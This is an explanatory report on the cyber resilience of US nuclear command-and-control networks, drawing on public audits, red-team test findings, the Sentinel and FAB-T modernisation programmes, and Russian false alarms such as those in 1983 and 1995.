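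Hackers broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The breach became public on 27 November 2026 and is the one that came closest to the command network in function. Cloud One hosts a program that combines air defense radar and other data from across North America. One source said the intruders had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the whole platform. Reuters couldn't establish whether they had stolen anything.

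No report says that the intruders entered the radar program, which belongs to air defense and is separate from the missile-warning system. The Associated Press reported that the breach had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026). The claim about classified systems came from a single source, and the Pentagon neither confirmed nor specifically denied the breach, as Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026) noted. That reassurance is provisional because the investigation is still under way. In 2023, Cloud One's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" in keeping intruders out. The response to the breach also blocked updates to programs on the platform, so staff couldn't repair newly disclosed flaws.

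### What can defenders do?

The Pentagon accredits chipmakers, often called trusted foundries, after vetting their staff and processes. This makes tampering at the factory harder, but accredited plants are few, often lag behind the best commercial ones and charge more for small orders. The accreditation rule covers custom chips but not commercial parts or most software. Accreditation also doesn't protect against a malicious design, because the factory makes whatever the designer sends.

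A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If researchers find a flaw in a component, the owner can look up which systems contain that component, which the SBIRS office could not have done in 2018. The list is fairly easy to produce for new software but much harder to reconstruct for old programs whose developers have gone. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds tampering, because the malicious code was hidden inside the company's own component and the list would have looked correct.

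Inspection works best when inspectors know what to look for. They can compare a chip with a trusted sample, or have two teams separately build a program from the same source code and check that the results match. Both methods take time and skilled people, and the second requires source code that commercial suppliers may refuse to share. Neither helps if the trusted sample or the source code is already compromised.

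Buying the same part from two suppliers protects against shortages and against a single tampered part disabling everything at once, but it raises the chance that at least one supplier is compromised. Suppose each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised is 0.01² = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percent. That tradeoff makes sense for radios that back each other up, because one supplier's bad parts would leave the other radios working, but not for equipment that holds secret codes, because one compromised supplier could be enough to leak them. Two suppliers that buy the same chip from one fourth-tier factory also remain open to a common-cause failure, and a buyer without a complete parts list would not know they share a source.

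## What have official tests and audits found?

Official reviewers have published much more about the computer security of American weapons in general than about the nuclear command network, NC3. The studies that describe successful break-ins don't name the weapons involved, and nearly all the reviews of NC3 itself are classified. The public record therefore shows more about what officials asked about NC3, and when, than about what they found.

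### A force that nobody had fully assessed

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) bases its conclusions on more than fifty briefings from officials, researchers and companies, not on new tests. A task force of 24 members worked on it for 18 months.

The Board sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws, while those in tiers III and IV can discover new ones. Attackers in tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The Board thought only a few countries could do this, such as the United States, Russia and China. One of its examples was a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s and bugged 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, so that every keystroke reached Soviet intelligence. The Americans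 learned of it only because another country's intelligence service tipped them off.

The Board wrote that the military regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability and readiness but had not assessed most of the systems "end-to-end" against a Tier V or VI attack. An end-to-end assessment follows an order or a warning through the whole chain, so it can expose weaknesses in the connections between parts that pass their own tests. The Board mentioned one partial exception, a 2007 Air Force study of the land-based missiles, but said it was not a complete assessment against a high-tier threat.

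Borja reads the report as saying that a full inspection had yet to take place "beyond the land-based nuclear missiles". The Board's wording is less reassuring, because it counted the work on the missiles as incomplete too. The passage does not mention Red Domino, the secret review of the missiles that investigators had finished in December 2011. The Board's members may not have seen that review, or may have been unable to cite it in a public report.

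In its most quoted sentence, the Board concluded that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical information technology would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. This conclusion covered the Pentagon's systems as a whole and drew partly on exercises in which small red teams, using tools anyone could download, caused so much disruption that the organizers had to start again without the intrusion. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer took the report to mean that the government could no longer assure that nuclear weapons systems would always work as designed. That goes further than the Board, which found that nobody had fully checked the nuclear systems but did not find that they had failed a check.

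The Board expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable, but "only because" of three factors other than the strength of the network's defenses: few states could mount a top-tier attack, those states had much to lose, and the United States could probably identify the attacker.

It recommended making Strategic Command responsible for keeping NC3 and the nuclear forces available during such an attack. It also proposed adding cyberattack to the "planning factors", the numbers the command uses to estimate how well its forces would perform. That would be difficult because the command's tests, as Hayes explains, measure how reliably NC3 works, while an intruder chooses the weakest point and changes methods after each failure. The Board found no existing metric that directly predicted a system's security.

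### The 2017 call for certification

The Defense Science Board's *Cyber Deterrence* (2017) urged the defense secretary to immediately order three kinds of checks on the nuclear forces, which suggests that nothing equivalent was in place.

Under the Board's proposal, the head of Strategic Command would assess the forces and NC3 every year and report a level of confidence that they could keep working through a top-tier attack, giving the technical reasons. The Board modeled this on the yearly report in which the defense and energy secretaries vouch for the reliability of nuclear warheads.

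The Board also wanted a cyber certification program. The certifiers would have to assume that an enemy had prepared extensively, using tampered parts, insiders and physical sabotage as well as remote hacking.

Finally, it proposed a permanent red team at the National Security Agency (NSA). The team would imitate Russian and Chinese attackers and report its findings to the defense secretary every quarter. The Board considered it vital that the team be independent of whoever ran the system being tested. The Board modeled the team on the Navy's security program for missile submarines, which has spent decades looking for ways an enemy might find the submarines.

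A yearly statement of confidence is only as good as the evidence behind it. Red teams supply the best evidence because they try to break in, but they can prove only that a way in exists. If they find none, the system may be secure, or they may have run out of time or ideas.

### What testers did to other weapons

The best-known accounts of hacked American weapons come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO's auditors read reports on tests that Pentagon teams, not GAO, had run between 2012 and 2017, mostly on weapons still in development. They also interviewed testers, NSA officials and staff from nine weapon programs.

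Nearly all the major programs that reached operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped them from carrying out their missions. The testers mostly used fairly simple methods. Two people got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords online that nobody had changed when installing the software. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens live and interfere with the system.

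The operators' reactions are more relevant to nuclear command than the passwords. When testers briefly disabled one system by rebooting it, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks. A missile crew whose screens go blank has the same difficulty telling a fault from an intrusion.

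Some programs also left known flaws in place. One team found that a program had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not implemented it, which they blamed on a contractor's error.

Some program officials thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than a real attacker would have. NSA officials and the test organizations disagreed because a real attacker has far more time and money. One test team had only 41 hours with a system. The program officials' doubts are more justified for individual results, since GAO acknowledged that its examples don't apply to every weapon and that a program can fix a flaw before the weapon enters service. One system kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical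 access.

GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its weapons' flaws. Two separate tests of one system can give a rough estimate of how many remain unknown. If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 4 on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 10 are also a third of all the flaws, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 18 (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain unknown. The real number would probably be higher, because testers look for the easiest way in and tend to find the same obvious flaws. The tests that GAO reviewed also generally excluded some targets, such as industrial control equipment, and did not cover counterfeit parts.

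### Did the tests include nuclear systems?

GAO named no weapons in the public version and left some details vague so that readers couldn't identify them. In October 2018, Sanger and Broad's New York Times report *'Insert 2 Quarters'* quoted GAO officials as saying that the programs under review included the Columbia-class missile submarine and the planned replacement for Minuteman.

The officials did not link either program to a particular test, though people often conclude that testers hacked nuclear weapons. Neither the submarine nor the missile had been built by 2018, and GAO noted that some programs were not yet far enough along for testing. The message telling users to insert two quarters therefore probably appeared on some other system. Both weapons also receive orders and are not part of the network that carries them. GAO's survey also covered radars and satellites, so it may have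 included some NC3 equipment, but no public source identifies any.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that checks whether new weapons work before mass production, has provided some public evidence about NC3 equipment. In 2015, its testers reported the lost and corrupted emergency messages on the FAB-T satellite terminals. The following year, according to Borja, the terminals failed too often to be tested realistically. These results are unusually specific, but they concern faulty equipment, not break-ins.

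DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the Columbia-class submarine. In the introduction, DOT&E promises to look for cyber vulnerabilities early, when they are cheaper to fix, but doesn't mention nuclear command.

Future reports may be harder to find. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". In mid-August, anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them, so the change hindered the public more than foreign intelligence services. POGO, which has posted copies, thinks the removal broke laws that require the Pentagon to publish such reports. A year earlier, POGO reported that DOT&E had lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programs it oversees from 251 to 152. That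 cut may matter more than the missing links, because flaws that tests would have revealed may not be found at all.

### The checks that Congress ordered

Congress adopted part of the Defense Science Board's advice in December 2017. Section 499 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the nuclear command system's cyber resilience at least once a year. They must judge whether the system could keep operating through an attack by Russia, China or any other adversary they identify, according to LegalFix's copy of the section, *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*. The requirement ends on 31 December 2032.

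The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, also defines two kinds of incident. An "intrusion" is a malicious act that breaks the system's security or puts it into an insecure state. An "anomaly" need only be something suspicious or abnormal that might threaten national security, so the term covers cases in which nobody yet knows whether a fault or an intruder is responsible.

The first assessment is classified, but Congress responded to it publicly in Section 1747 of the 2021 defense act. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the section gave the defense secretary until 1 October 2021 to submit a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the assessment's "findings and recommendations". The Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote the provision, also wanted a concept for defending the system against cyberattack and a way to make sure the Pentagon did the work.

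Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the assessment had "rung alarm bells" in Congress, but its reporters got no details. The committee's spokesperson cited the classification, Strategic Command said it could not comment, and several other knowledgeable people declined to speak. The alarm is therefore inferred from the wording of the law. The inference is reasonable, since Congress would have little reason to demand a funded plan if the assessment had found nothing to fix. The law doesn't specify whether the problems were holes an intruder could use or slower-moving issues such as staffing and unclear responsibilities.

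The yearly assessment also lacks the independence that the Board wanted for its red team. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary made Strategic Command the single operational commander for NC3 in 2018. One of the two commanders who assess the network therefore also runs it. That commander knows the network well but has an interest in a favorable result.

Section 1644 of the 2022 defense act ordered an independent review, known as the Failsafe Review, of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system used to judge whether an attack is under way. One purpose was to prevent cyberattacks and other risks from leading to unauthorized or inadvertent use of a nuclear weapon. The yearly assessment covers whether the network could still operate under attack (the "always" requirement), while the Failsafe Review also covers the prevention of unauthorized or inadvertent use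 (the "never" requirement). A network could pass the yearly assessment by delivering every genuine order under attack and still be vulnerable to false ones. The Biden administration endorsed the review in its 2022 statement of nuclear policy.

Section 1512 of the 2024 act added a requirement for a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3. This presumably means the military should plan its defenses around what particular enemies can do, instead of working through a general list of security measures. In GAO's study, for example, officials from one defense agency were confident in their systems' security and offered a list of installed safeguards as evidence, but they had no test results. Other officials told GAO that break-in tests were better evidence than such paperwork.

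The Congressional Research Service described all three requirements in January 2026 without giving results for any of them.

### An audit of the repairs

In January 2026, the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, opened an audit of "high-risk" NC3 systems to assess how effectively the Pentagon has acted to reduce their cybersecurity risks. That objective suggests that officials had already identified some risks. The announcement doesn't name the systems or explain what makes them high-risk, and it allows the auditors to change the objective as they go.

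The public may never learn much more than this. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examines how well that control would survive a nuclear strike, but it is classified, and the office offers no redacted version. The findings of an earlier audit on suppliers to nuclear command systems are also secret.

### Do repeated findings mean that nothing gets fixed?

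Advisers said in 2013 that the Pentagon hadn't fully assessed the nuclear forces, and they were still calling for regular assessments in 2017. The first yearly assessment led Congress to demand a repair plan by late 2021, more than eight years after the 2013 warning. In 2026, auditors set out to check whether the military's measures were working.

A series of critical reports can also mean that people are looking harder. Before 2017, no law required a yearly assessment, so there were fewer opportunities to find problems. New equipment brings new flaws, and attackers improve, so a system that passed one year may need more work the next. The reports also examined different things, so they can't be counted as repeated findings of one unrepaired fault.

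Evidence of neglect is much stronger when inspectors find the same flaw twice in the same system. GAO found that 19 of 20 previously identified flaws in an unnamed weapon had not been corrected. Loose circuit cards also cut off missile squadrons in 1998 and again in 2010, though by accident. Nobody has published a comparable case of a cyber flaw in the nuclear command network that officials knew about and left open.

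The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, said NC3 "remains assured and effective" and that the government was taking steps to improve network defense, authentication and data integrity. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this assessment could be true only at one point in time. That is fair, but it applies equally to a critical audit.

Officials won't list the repairs because doing so would reveal past weaknesses, some of which might remain elsewhere. Sanger and Broad found that the Pentagon would speak only in vague generalities and insisted that any public discussion would invite attacks. The Defense Science Board gave a more persuasive reason for caution in 2017. It argued that merely appearing vulnerable was dangerous, because in a crisis an enemy might be tempted to attack forces it believed it could disable. Yet the Board published its own concerns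 in general terms, so it evidently saw no harm in admitting a problem.

Officials can also fairly say that a flaw in a test report does not by itself give an intruder a usable attack. The intruder might also have to get into a network, move to the right computer, avoid detection, understand unfamiliar equipment and act at the right moment. If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance of success, for example, the attack would work about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

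That argument is weaker when there are many flaws, because each may open another route. With twenty independent routes, each with the same 3 percent chance, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. This assumes that the intruder can try every route, which alert operators would prevent by noticing the early failures. In several of the tests that GAO reviewed, the operators noticed nothing. GAO also warned that attackers can combine flaws that look minor individually into a serious attack, so a program that repairs only its worst flaws may still be exposed.

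Whether the military is fixing flaws faster than it finds them therefore matters more than any single finding, and the military could disclose this without describing a flaw. GAO reported a repair rate of "1 of 20" without identifying the weapon. The military could do the same for NC3 by publishing a yearly count of problems found and fixed, although a low repair rate could itself create the appearance of weakness that the Board feared.

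## Is the old equipment safer than what is replacing it?

The military can also remove a flaw by replacing the equipment, and it is now replacing much of the nuclear command network. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing the network would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Generals have often said that the age of the existing equipment protects it from hackers. If they are right, the money spent on replacing it will make the network easier to attack.

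### The case for age

Old systems usually have few connections. The Minuteman cable joins a squadron's silos and control centers only to one another, so someone on another continent has no obvious way to send data over it. The hardware is also rare, so an attacker would struggle to find a 1970s military computer to practice on, and malware written for Windows won't run on one.

Old programs tend to be short, because memory was expensive. Suppose that programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 5,000 lines of code. A 20,000-line program would then contain 4 flaws, and engineers could look for them by reading all of it. A 5-million-line program would contain 1,000. Long service helps too, because operators have had decades to discover the ordinary faults. (They don't always act on them, as the loose circuit cards in the Minuteman computers showed.)

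One nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, about two years after the Pentagon had planned to replace it. Floppy disks can carry malware, although Borja reports that generals repeatedly said nobody could hack one. The first known ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, spread on floppy disks in 1989. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, found in 2011 that most malware was only about 125 lines long. At 40 characters a line, that is 5,000 characters, which would fit on even the earliest eight-inch disks, since they held about 80,000. Borja agrees with the generals that the disks make an attacker's work harder, because computers don't automatically run programs from them and malicious code has few other files to hide among.

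Age therefore protects equipment best against a distant attacker with ready-made tools, but a foreign intelligence service could buy surplus hardware, steal manuals or recruit a retired engineer. The protection also lasts only as long as the equipment stays as isolated as it was when new.

### What decades of upgrades add

Most old systems contain newer parts. The Minuteman network combines cable from the 1960s, encryption from the 1970s and consoles from the 1990s. In about 2006, Adkins described a plan to connect security cameras at the silos by Wi-Fi, with relays across the missile fields. The same wireless network might later have served portable devices and, if the National Security Agency approved, become part of the missiles' command system. Another proposal would have let the Air Force change the silos' codes remotely, which would have saved technicians many trips but created a new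 route to the codes. Both proposals needed funding, so they don't show what the Air Force built. If built, either one would have made "an isolated cable from the 1960s" a poor description of the network.

Pentagon testers have found additions of this kind. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its fiscal 2018 report, describes preliminary assessments of several systems and networks that were decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. The testers found technology updates that were not in the original design or security plan and could give an attacker a way in. DOT&E did not name the systems or say whether any were nuclear. It also took part in secret assessments of NC3 that year. The finding is good evidence against assuming that an old system is secure, but it doesn't prove that anyone had made such an addition to the nuclear network.

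Technicians can make these additions innocently. Someone who can't find a replacement for a broken disk drive might install a modern device that imitates it. The old computer works as before, but the new device has its own firmware and perhaps a USB port, neither of which the security plan covers. Borja notes that hackers have used poorly protected medical devices to get into hospitals' wider networks and remove data.

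Old systems also predate many current security standards, and it isn't always clear how to test them against those standards. The parts and people needed to maintain these systems are disappearing too. Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) describes obsolete parts, shortages of materials and a shrinking number of manufacturers. When the Pentagon reviewed the rising cost of Minuteman's replacement, it named an "atrophied" missile industry as one of the causes.

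Shortages of expertise and parts weaken security as well as reliability. If nobody understands a program well enough to change it, a known flaw can't be fixed. The Air Force also uses up parts in several test flights a year, and GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) warns that the Air Force may have to keep finding enough of them for another two decades.

### Fiber in place of the Minuteman cable

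Sentinel will replace Minuteman III with a new missile and new silos, control centers and communications. An Associated Press report in Air Force Times, *New ICBM will take US nuclear missiles out of Cold War era*, warned of vulnerabilities that "the analog Minuteman missiles have never faced". "Analog" is misleading because Minuteman has used a digital network since the early 1960s. Sentinel's network will differ mainly in how much data it can carry and, potentially, in how many missiles each crew can reach.

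The old cable's slowness has given it a little protection. At 1,300 bits per second, a one-megabyte file would take about an hour and 40 minutes to cross it and would hold up every other message for that time. On an ordinary gigabit fiber link, the same file would take eight thousandths of a second. But the slowness would not stop a small malicious program, since one of 5,000 characters would cross in about half a minute.

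The bigger risk is that each control center could reach more missiles. Adkins explained that a "net-centric" design could let one crew command any missile in its wing, or even in the entire force, instead of only the fifty in its squadron. It could also reduce each squadron's control centers from five to one. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 8* reports that fiber may let the Air Force halve the present total of 45 centers. If every center could reach all 450 silos, an intruder in one center would have access to nine times as many silos as today, but would still need codes. Fewer centers would also leave fewer crews to vote on a launch or take over from one another. Fiber doesn't make these changes necessary, because designers could install it and still confine each center to one squadron.

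Fiber has substantial advantages over the old cable. It resists the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion and can run more than 100 miles without a repeater. It has enough capacity for strong encryption, which slowed the old cable, and for live video from the silos. "Fiber optics will allow all that data to come back," Lieutenant Colonel Eric Green, a Sentinel program officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Better data could have shortened the search for the cause of the 2010 blackout. Designers could also give each site its own channel, so that one badly timed transmitter would no longer jam the others.

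The Air Force could not get most of this by upgrading the copper. A 2002 study that Adkins cites found that home broadband technology might raise the speed to between 64,000 and 128,000 bits per second. Going much faster would require crews to bury, harden and power new repeaters, which could introduce weaknesses of their own.

Work on the new network is at an early stage. Contractors broke ground on a pilot stretch near Kimball, Nebraska, on 24 June 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command (2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the Air Force planned to start laying 5,000 miles of fiber in 2027. Air Force Global Strike Command has also notified landowners that the Air Force may need sites for communications towers. Radio links would give the missiles another channel if someone cut the fiber, but outsiders could try to jam the links.

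The software is less settled than the cable. In February 2026, GAO reported that progress was slower than expected. The Air Force and its contractor had not finalized the software's design or the measures for tracking its development, and they were replanning the delivery schedule. The missile's first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028, and the estimated cost of the whole program had reached at least $141 billion. In July, GAO's annual review of weapons programs again found serious cost, schedule and design problems with Sentinel, while several other nuclear programs were advancing, according to Defense Daily.

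One advantage of delay at this stage is that engineers can still make the unfinished design more secure. But managers of a program years behind schedule may cut security testing to save time.

### New satellites, and terminals that lost messages

In 2025 the Pentagon finished moving from its old Milstar communications satellites to Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, according to *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026), testimony by the Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy and requirements. The new satellites can carry up to 8.2 million bits per second to a suitable terminal, enough for voice conferences among leaders.

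The Space Force wants to follow its next few large missile-warning satellites with many smaller ones in lower orbits. An enemy would find it harder to destroy them all. But satellites that share a design also share its flaws, and one bad software update could disable a large number at once.

Some of the FAB-T terminals that link command posts and aircraft to the AEHF satellites also control those satellites and manage their encryption keys, so a compromised terminal could threaten satellite control and encryption as well as the messages passing through it.

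DOT&E's *FAB-T* gives the original account of the 2015 tests in which nuclear emergency messages arrived corrupted or not at all. AEHF satellites aim narrow beams at different areas, and a ground terminal sometimes missed messages after switching beams. Messages written with an older Milstar program also failed. The program manager traced these failures to faulty software. The contractor fixed most of the faults, but testers found new ones when they flew the system again on 24 June 2015.

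The hardware was a separate problem. The airborne terminal ran for an average of 131 hours between critical failures, according to DOT&E's *FAB-T* chapter of the following year, when the requirement was 665. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of getting through a flight of *t* hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−t/M)

where *M* is the average time between failures. For a 24-hour flight, that gives 83 percent for the terminal as tested and 96 percent for one that met the requirement. So a critical failure would interrupt about one such flight in six, against one in twenty-eight.

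In December 2014, an Air Force team also spent three days at the contractor's plant looking for security flaws in one of the terminals, but DOT&E did not publish the team's findings.

By 2019, engineers had fixed many of the faults, but each new version of the software brought others. DOT&E's *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)* reports that most appeared only on live networks, because the test networks didn't reproduce the number and variety of old terminals that FAB-T had to work with. The Air Force had approved production of all 84 planned command post terminals in February 2019, eight months before the main operational test began. Strategic Command started using some of them early, in June, partly to expose such faults.

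DOT&E then withheld its next report on the terminals, and in the 2021 edition it moved the results to a restricted version. Inside Defense reported that the operational test would not finish until the end of fiscal 2023, three years late, partly because of new tests against jamming and the signal disturbances that nuclear explosions cause. In February 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, testified that the command post terminals were "nearing fully-fielded status". "Fielded" refers to how many terminals the military had installed, not how well they worked. The military probably fixed the message failures of 2015 before it relied on the terminals, but it has published no test results that confirm this.

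### Commercial satellites and shared networks

A commercial operator with thousands of satellites can lose several without interrupting its service, and it replaces them much faster than the military does. The Pentagon hopes to use commercial systems for nuclear communications, which could give it an extra route that an enemy would have trouble destroying.

The network's owner would then depend on a company's staff, ground stations and software updates. In February 2022, intruders got into the management network of Viasat, an American satellite company, and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The satellite was unharmed. In July 2025, SpaceX's Starlink service went down worldwide for about two and a half hours despite its thousands of satellites, a failure the company blamed on its own internal software. Commercial equipment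 also isn't built to keep working through a nuclear explosion, as Adkins pointed out, so it makes more sense as an additional peacetime route than as the one that has to survive a war.

Officials have discussed linking the nuclear command network more closely to the systems that direct conventional forces. The two already share AEHF satellites, FAB-T terminals, and some missile-warning radars that also support missile defense. Adkins thought the next generation of missile communications could join the Global Information Grid, then the Pentagon's name for its worldwide information network.

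Sharing equipment with conventional forces saves money and gives nuclear orders more routes. Equipment in daily use also gets more practical testing than equipment reserved for a nuclear war. But every added user and connection increases the attack surface, and intruders can exploit the trust between networks. In one exercise described in DOT&E's 2018 chapter, a red team broke into one command's network, and a second team used that access to attack another command. The physicist James Acton has also warned that an attack on shared systems in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one.

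The military could send nuclear and conventional messages through the same satellite without fully merging the networks. If nuclear messages keep their own encryption, terminals and reserved capacity, an intruder in the conventional system might delay them but would have trouble reading or forging them. Sharing terminals, administrators and software as well would remove much of that protection.

### Is delay the greater risk?

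Gebara told Congress in April 2026 that keeping the old systems was no longer an option and that the military had to modernize promptly or face "capability shortfalls". He said the Air Force was adding advanced cybersecurity programs to the new equipment.

Critics worry more about what modernization adds. Andrew Futter, a British political scientist who wrote *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), has argued that as nuclear systems grow more complex, they can fail in more ways and attackers have more ways to break in. The Defense Science Board has warned against connecting such systems to networks by default.

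These positions conflict less than they seem to. Gebara's best evidence concerns worn-out equipment, while the critics object mainly to complexity and connections. The Air Force could replace a failing computer with a new one that has no more connections. Gebara was also asking for money, and his deadline is less firm than his testimony suggests. According to the Arms Control Association, GAO reported that operating Minuteman III through 2050 was "feasible", though with growing problems over parts.

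Officials are right that waiting indefinitely is dangerous, since old equipment will eventually fail or accumulate improvised repairs, but the evidence doesn't support hurrying. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2017 describes room-sized sets of equipment that were supposed to improve and centralize the defense of military networks. The Army and the Air Force began installing them in 2016 without the usual independent security assessment. An assessment in September 2017 found important weaknesses in the equipment, procedures and training. Staff already struggling with the old network's problems had to deal with the new equipment's problems as well.

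### While old and new run together

The Air Force will have to operate Minuteman III and Sentinel side by side for years. Before the delays, it planned to retire Minuteman in 2036. If Sentinel enters service in the early 2030s, as Gebara said, and the last Minuteman stays until 2050, the overlap could approach two decades. Kravitsky, an official from the task force managing the change, told a Cheyenne audience that it was "way more difficult than putting holes in the ground where you had nothing before", according to the News Letter Journal.

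The transition could be riskier than either the old network alone or the finished new one. The old cable has to keep working for as long as any Minuteman depends on it, so the military must guard and repair both networks. Crews and technicians will have to know two sets of procedures. At some point the two networks will also have to exchange information, if only because commanders need a single picture of the whole force.

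The FAB-T tests showed how quickly this becomes complicated. Six kinds of terminal that must all work together make 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If the military adds three new kinds before it retires any, the number of pairs rises to 36, and each software update could disrupt some of them. Engineers often bridge such mismatches with a gateway, a device that translates between old and new equipment. A gateway can undo the isolation that protected the old equipment, because an intruder who takes over the gateway may be able to send messages that the old system accepts without checking them.

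Running Minuteman and Sentinel side by side can also make the network safer for a time. Sentinel's software won't run on Minuteman's computers, so a flaw in that software shouldn't disable both missiles. If the two networks are independent, the old one can serve as a fallback while engineers find the new one's early faults. The advantage disappears if both depend on the same gateway, power supply or administrator's password.

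GAO found in 2025 that the Air Force had plans for the transition but no plan for managing its risks. The Air Force agreed to write one, and GAO later noted that it aimed to finish in 2026. The Air Force has already taken one silo at F.E. Warren out of service for the transition. It has also arranged for most of its fifty empty silos to be at that base, which is due to convert first, so it should be able to begin there without removing many working missiles.

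### Design choices that matter more than age

Separation has the best evidence behind it. In the 2017 exercises, defenders were more likely to stop a realistic attack on a small headquarters network with a few hundred users than on a large one. The successful networks typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. On the Air Force's general network, which had about 800,000 users, red teams found it easy to work unnoticed. At one defender for every 300 users, that network would have nearly 2,700 defenders. DOT&E recommended dividing networks into segments, removing connections that a mission doesn't need and relying less on defenses at the outer boundary. These were ordinary military networks, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to nuclear command, which needs relatively few users.

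Backup channels should differ in how they work as well as where they run. A second fiber line protects against a plow cutting the first, while a radio or satellite link also protects against a fault in the fiber equipment. Adkins described a hybrid in which a single site could receive an order by satellite and pass it to the rest of its squadron by cable. This would help if most of the antennas were destroyed, but it would also let a false message spread from one site unless every silo checked it independently.

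The aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles provide another such channel, but its future is unsettled. The Navy's next relay aircraft will pass orders only to submarines. In November 2025 the Pentagon assigned the Air Force to replace the airborne command post, and in April 2026 the Air Force was still planning what to build. The current E-6B is due to serve until fiscal 2038, so further delay could leave the missiles without their main alternative to the ground network.

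A fallback can be very simple because a launch order is short. At 8 bits each, its roughly 150 characters come to about 1,200 bits, which AEHF's slowest setting, 75 bits per second, would carry in about 16 seconds. Leaders need fast links for conferences, video and detailed warning data, but not for the order itself. The military could keep a slow channel, run by a small program that engineers can check line by line, in case the complex network fails. It would have to test that channel regularly and resist adding features.

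Old and new systems differ most in how they are patched. DOT&E described one command that fixed every flaw testers had found within 60 days, and the testers confirmed the fixes. The missile force has trouble patching that quickly. Borja explains that maintenance can take a missile out of service, so planners may have to assign its target to another missile, typically 45 days ahead. Sentinel's modular design should make it easier to change one part without affecting the rest. But sending updates over the new network would also give an intruder a route for malicious code. Fixes can also create new faults, as FAB-T engineers repeatedly found.

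Digital signatures on updates and a test network that includes actual old equipment would reduce both dangers. The Air Force could also update one squadron first and wait before updating the rest. A bad update would then affect at most 50 of the 450 silos, although the other 400 would keep the known flaw for longer.

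## What is known about other nuclear states' networks?

The American record of failures is fuller than other nuclear states' because the United States publishes more, and its network is not known to be worse. Evidence about other nuclear states comes mainly from leaks, foreign intelligence, journalists and brief official statements. Much of it concerns bases, offices and suppliers, so the significance of each incident depends on how close it came to the links that carry warnings and orders.

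### False alarms in Moscow

Russia's best-documented failures occurred in its warning system. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, its designers had tried to prevent such errors by having the satellites watch the edge of the Earth, where natural events were less likely to resemble a launch, whereas American satellites look down at the whole Earth.

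Russia Matters reports that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real attack to be massive and partly because ground radars had found nothing. An intruder in the satellite system could have removed the first doubt by adding more missiles to the display, but would have had to compromise the radars separately to remove the second.

In January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from near the Norwegian coast. Blair wrote in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats, that the alert activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase. Officers took about eight minutes to decide that the rocket was harmless, which left roughly two minutes before the deadline for a launch decision. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the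 launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The danger of this incident remains disputed. Russian officials said the West had exaggerated it, and Blair's own outline for the commission has "how serious?" beside it. But the warning reached the president, so it came closer to a launch decision than any other known Russian false alarm. The false alarm required no equipment failure, since the radars had correctly tracked a real object.

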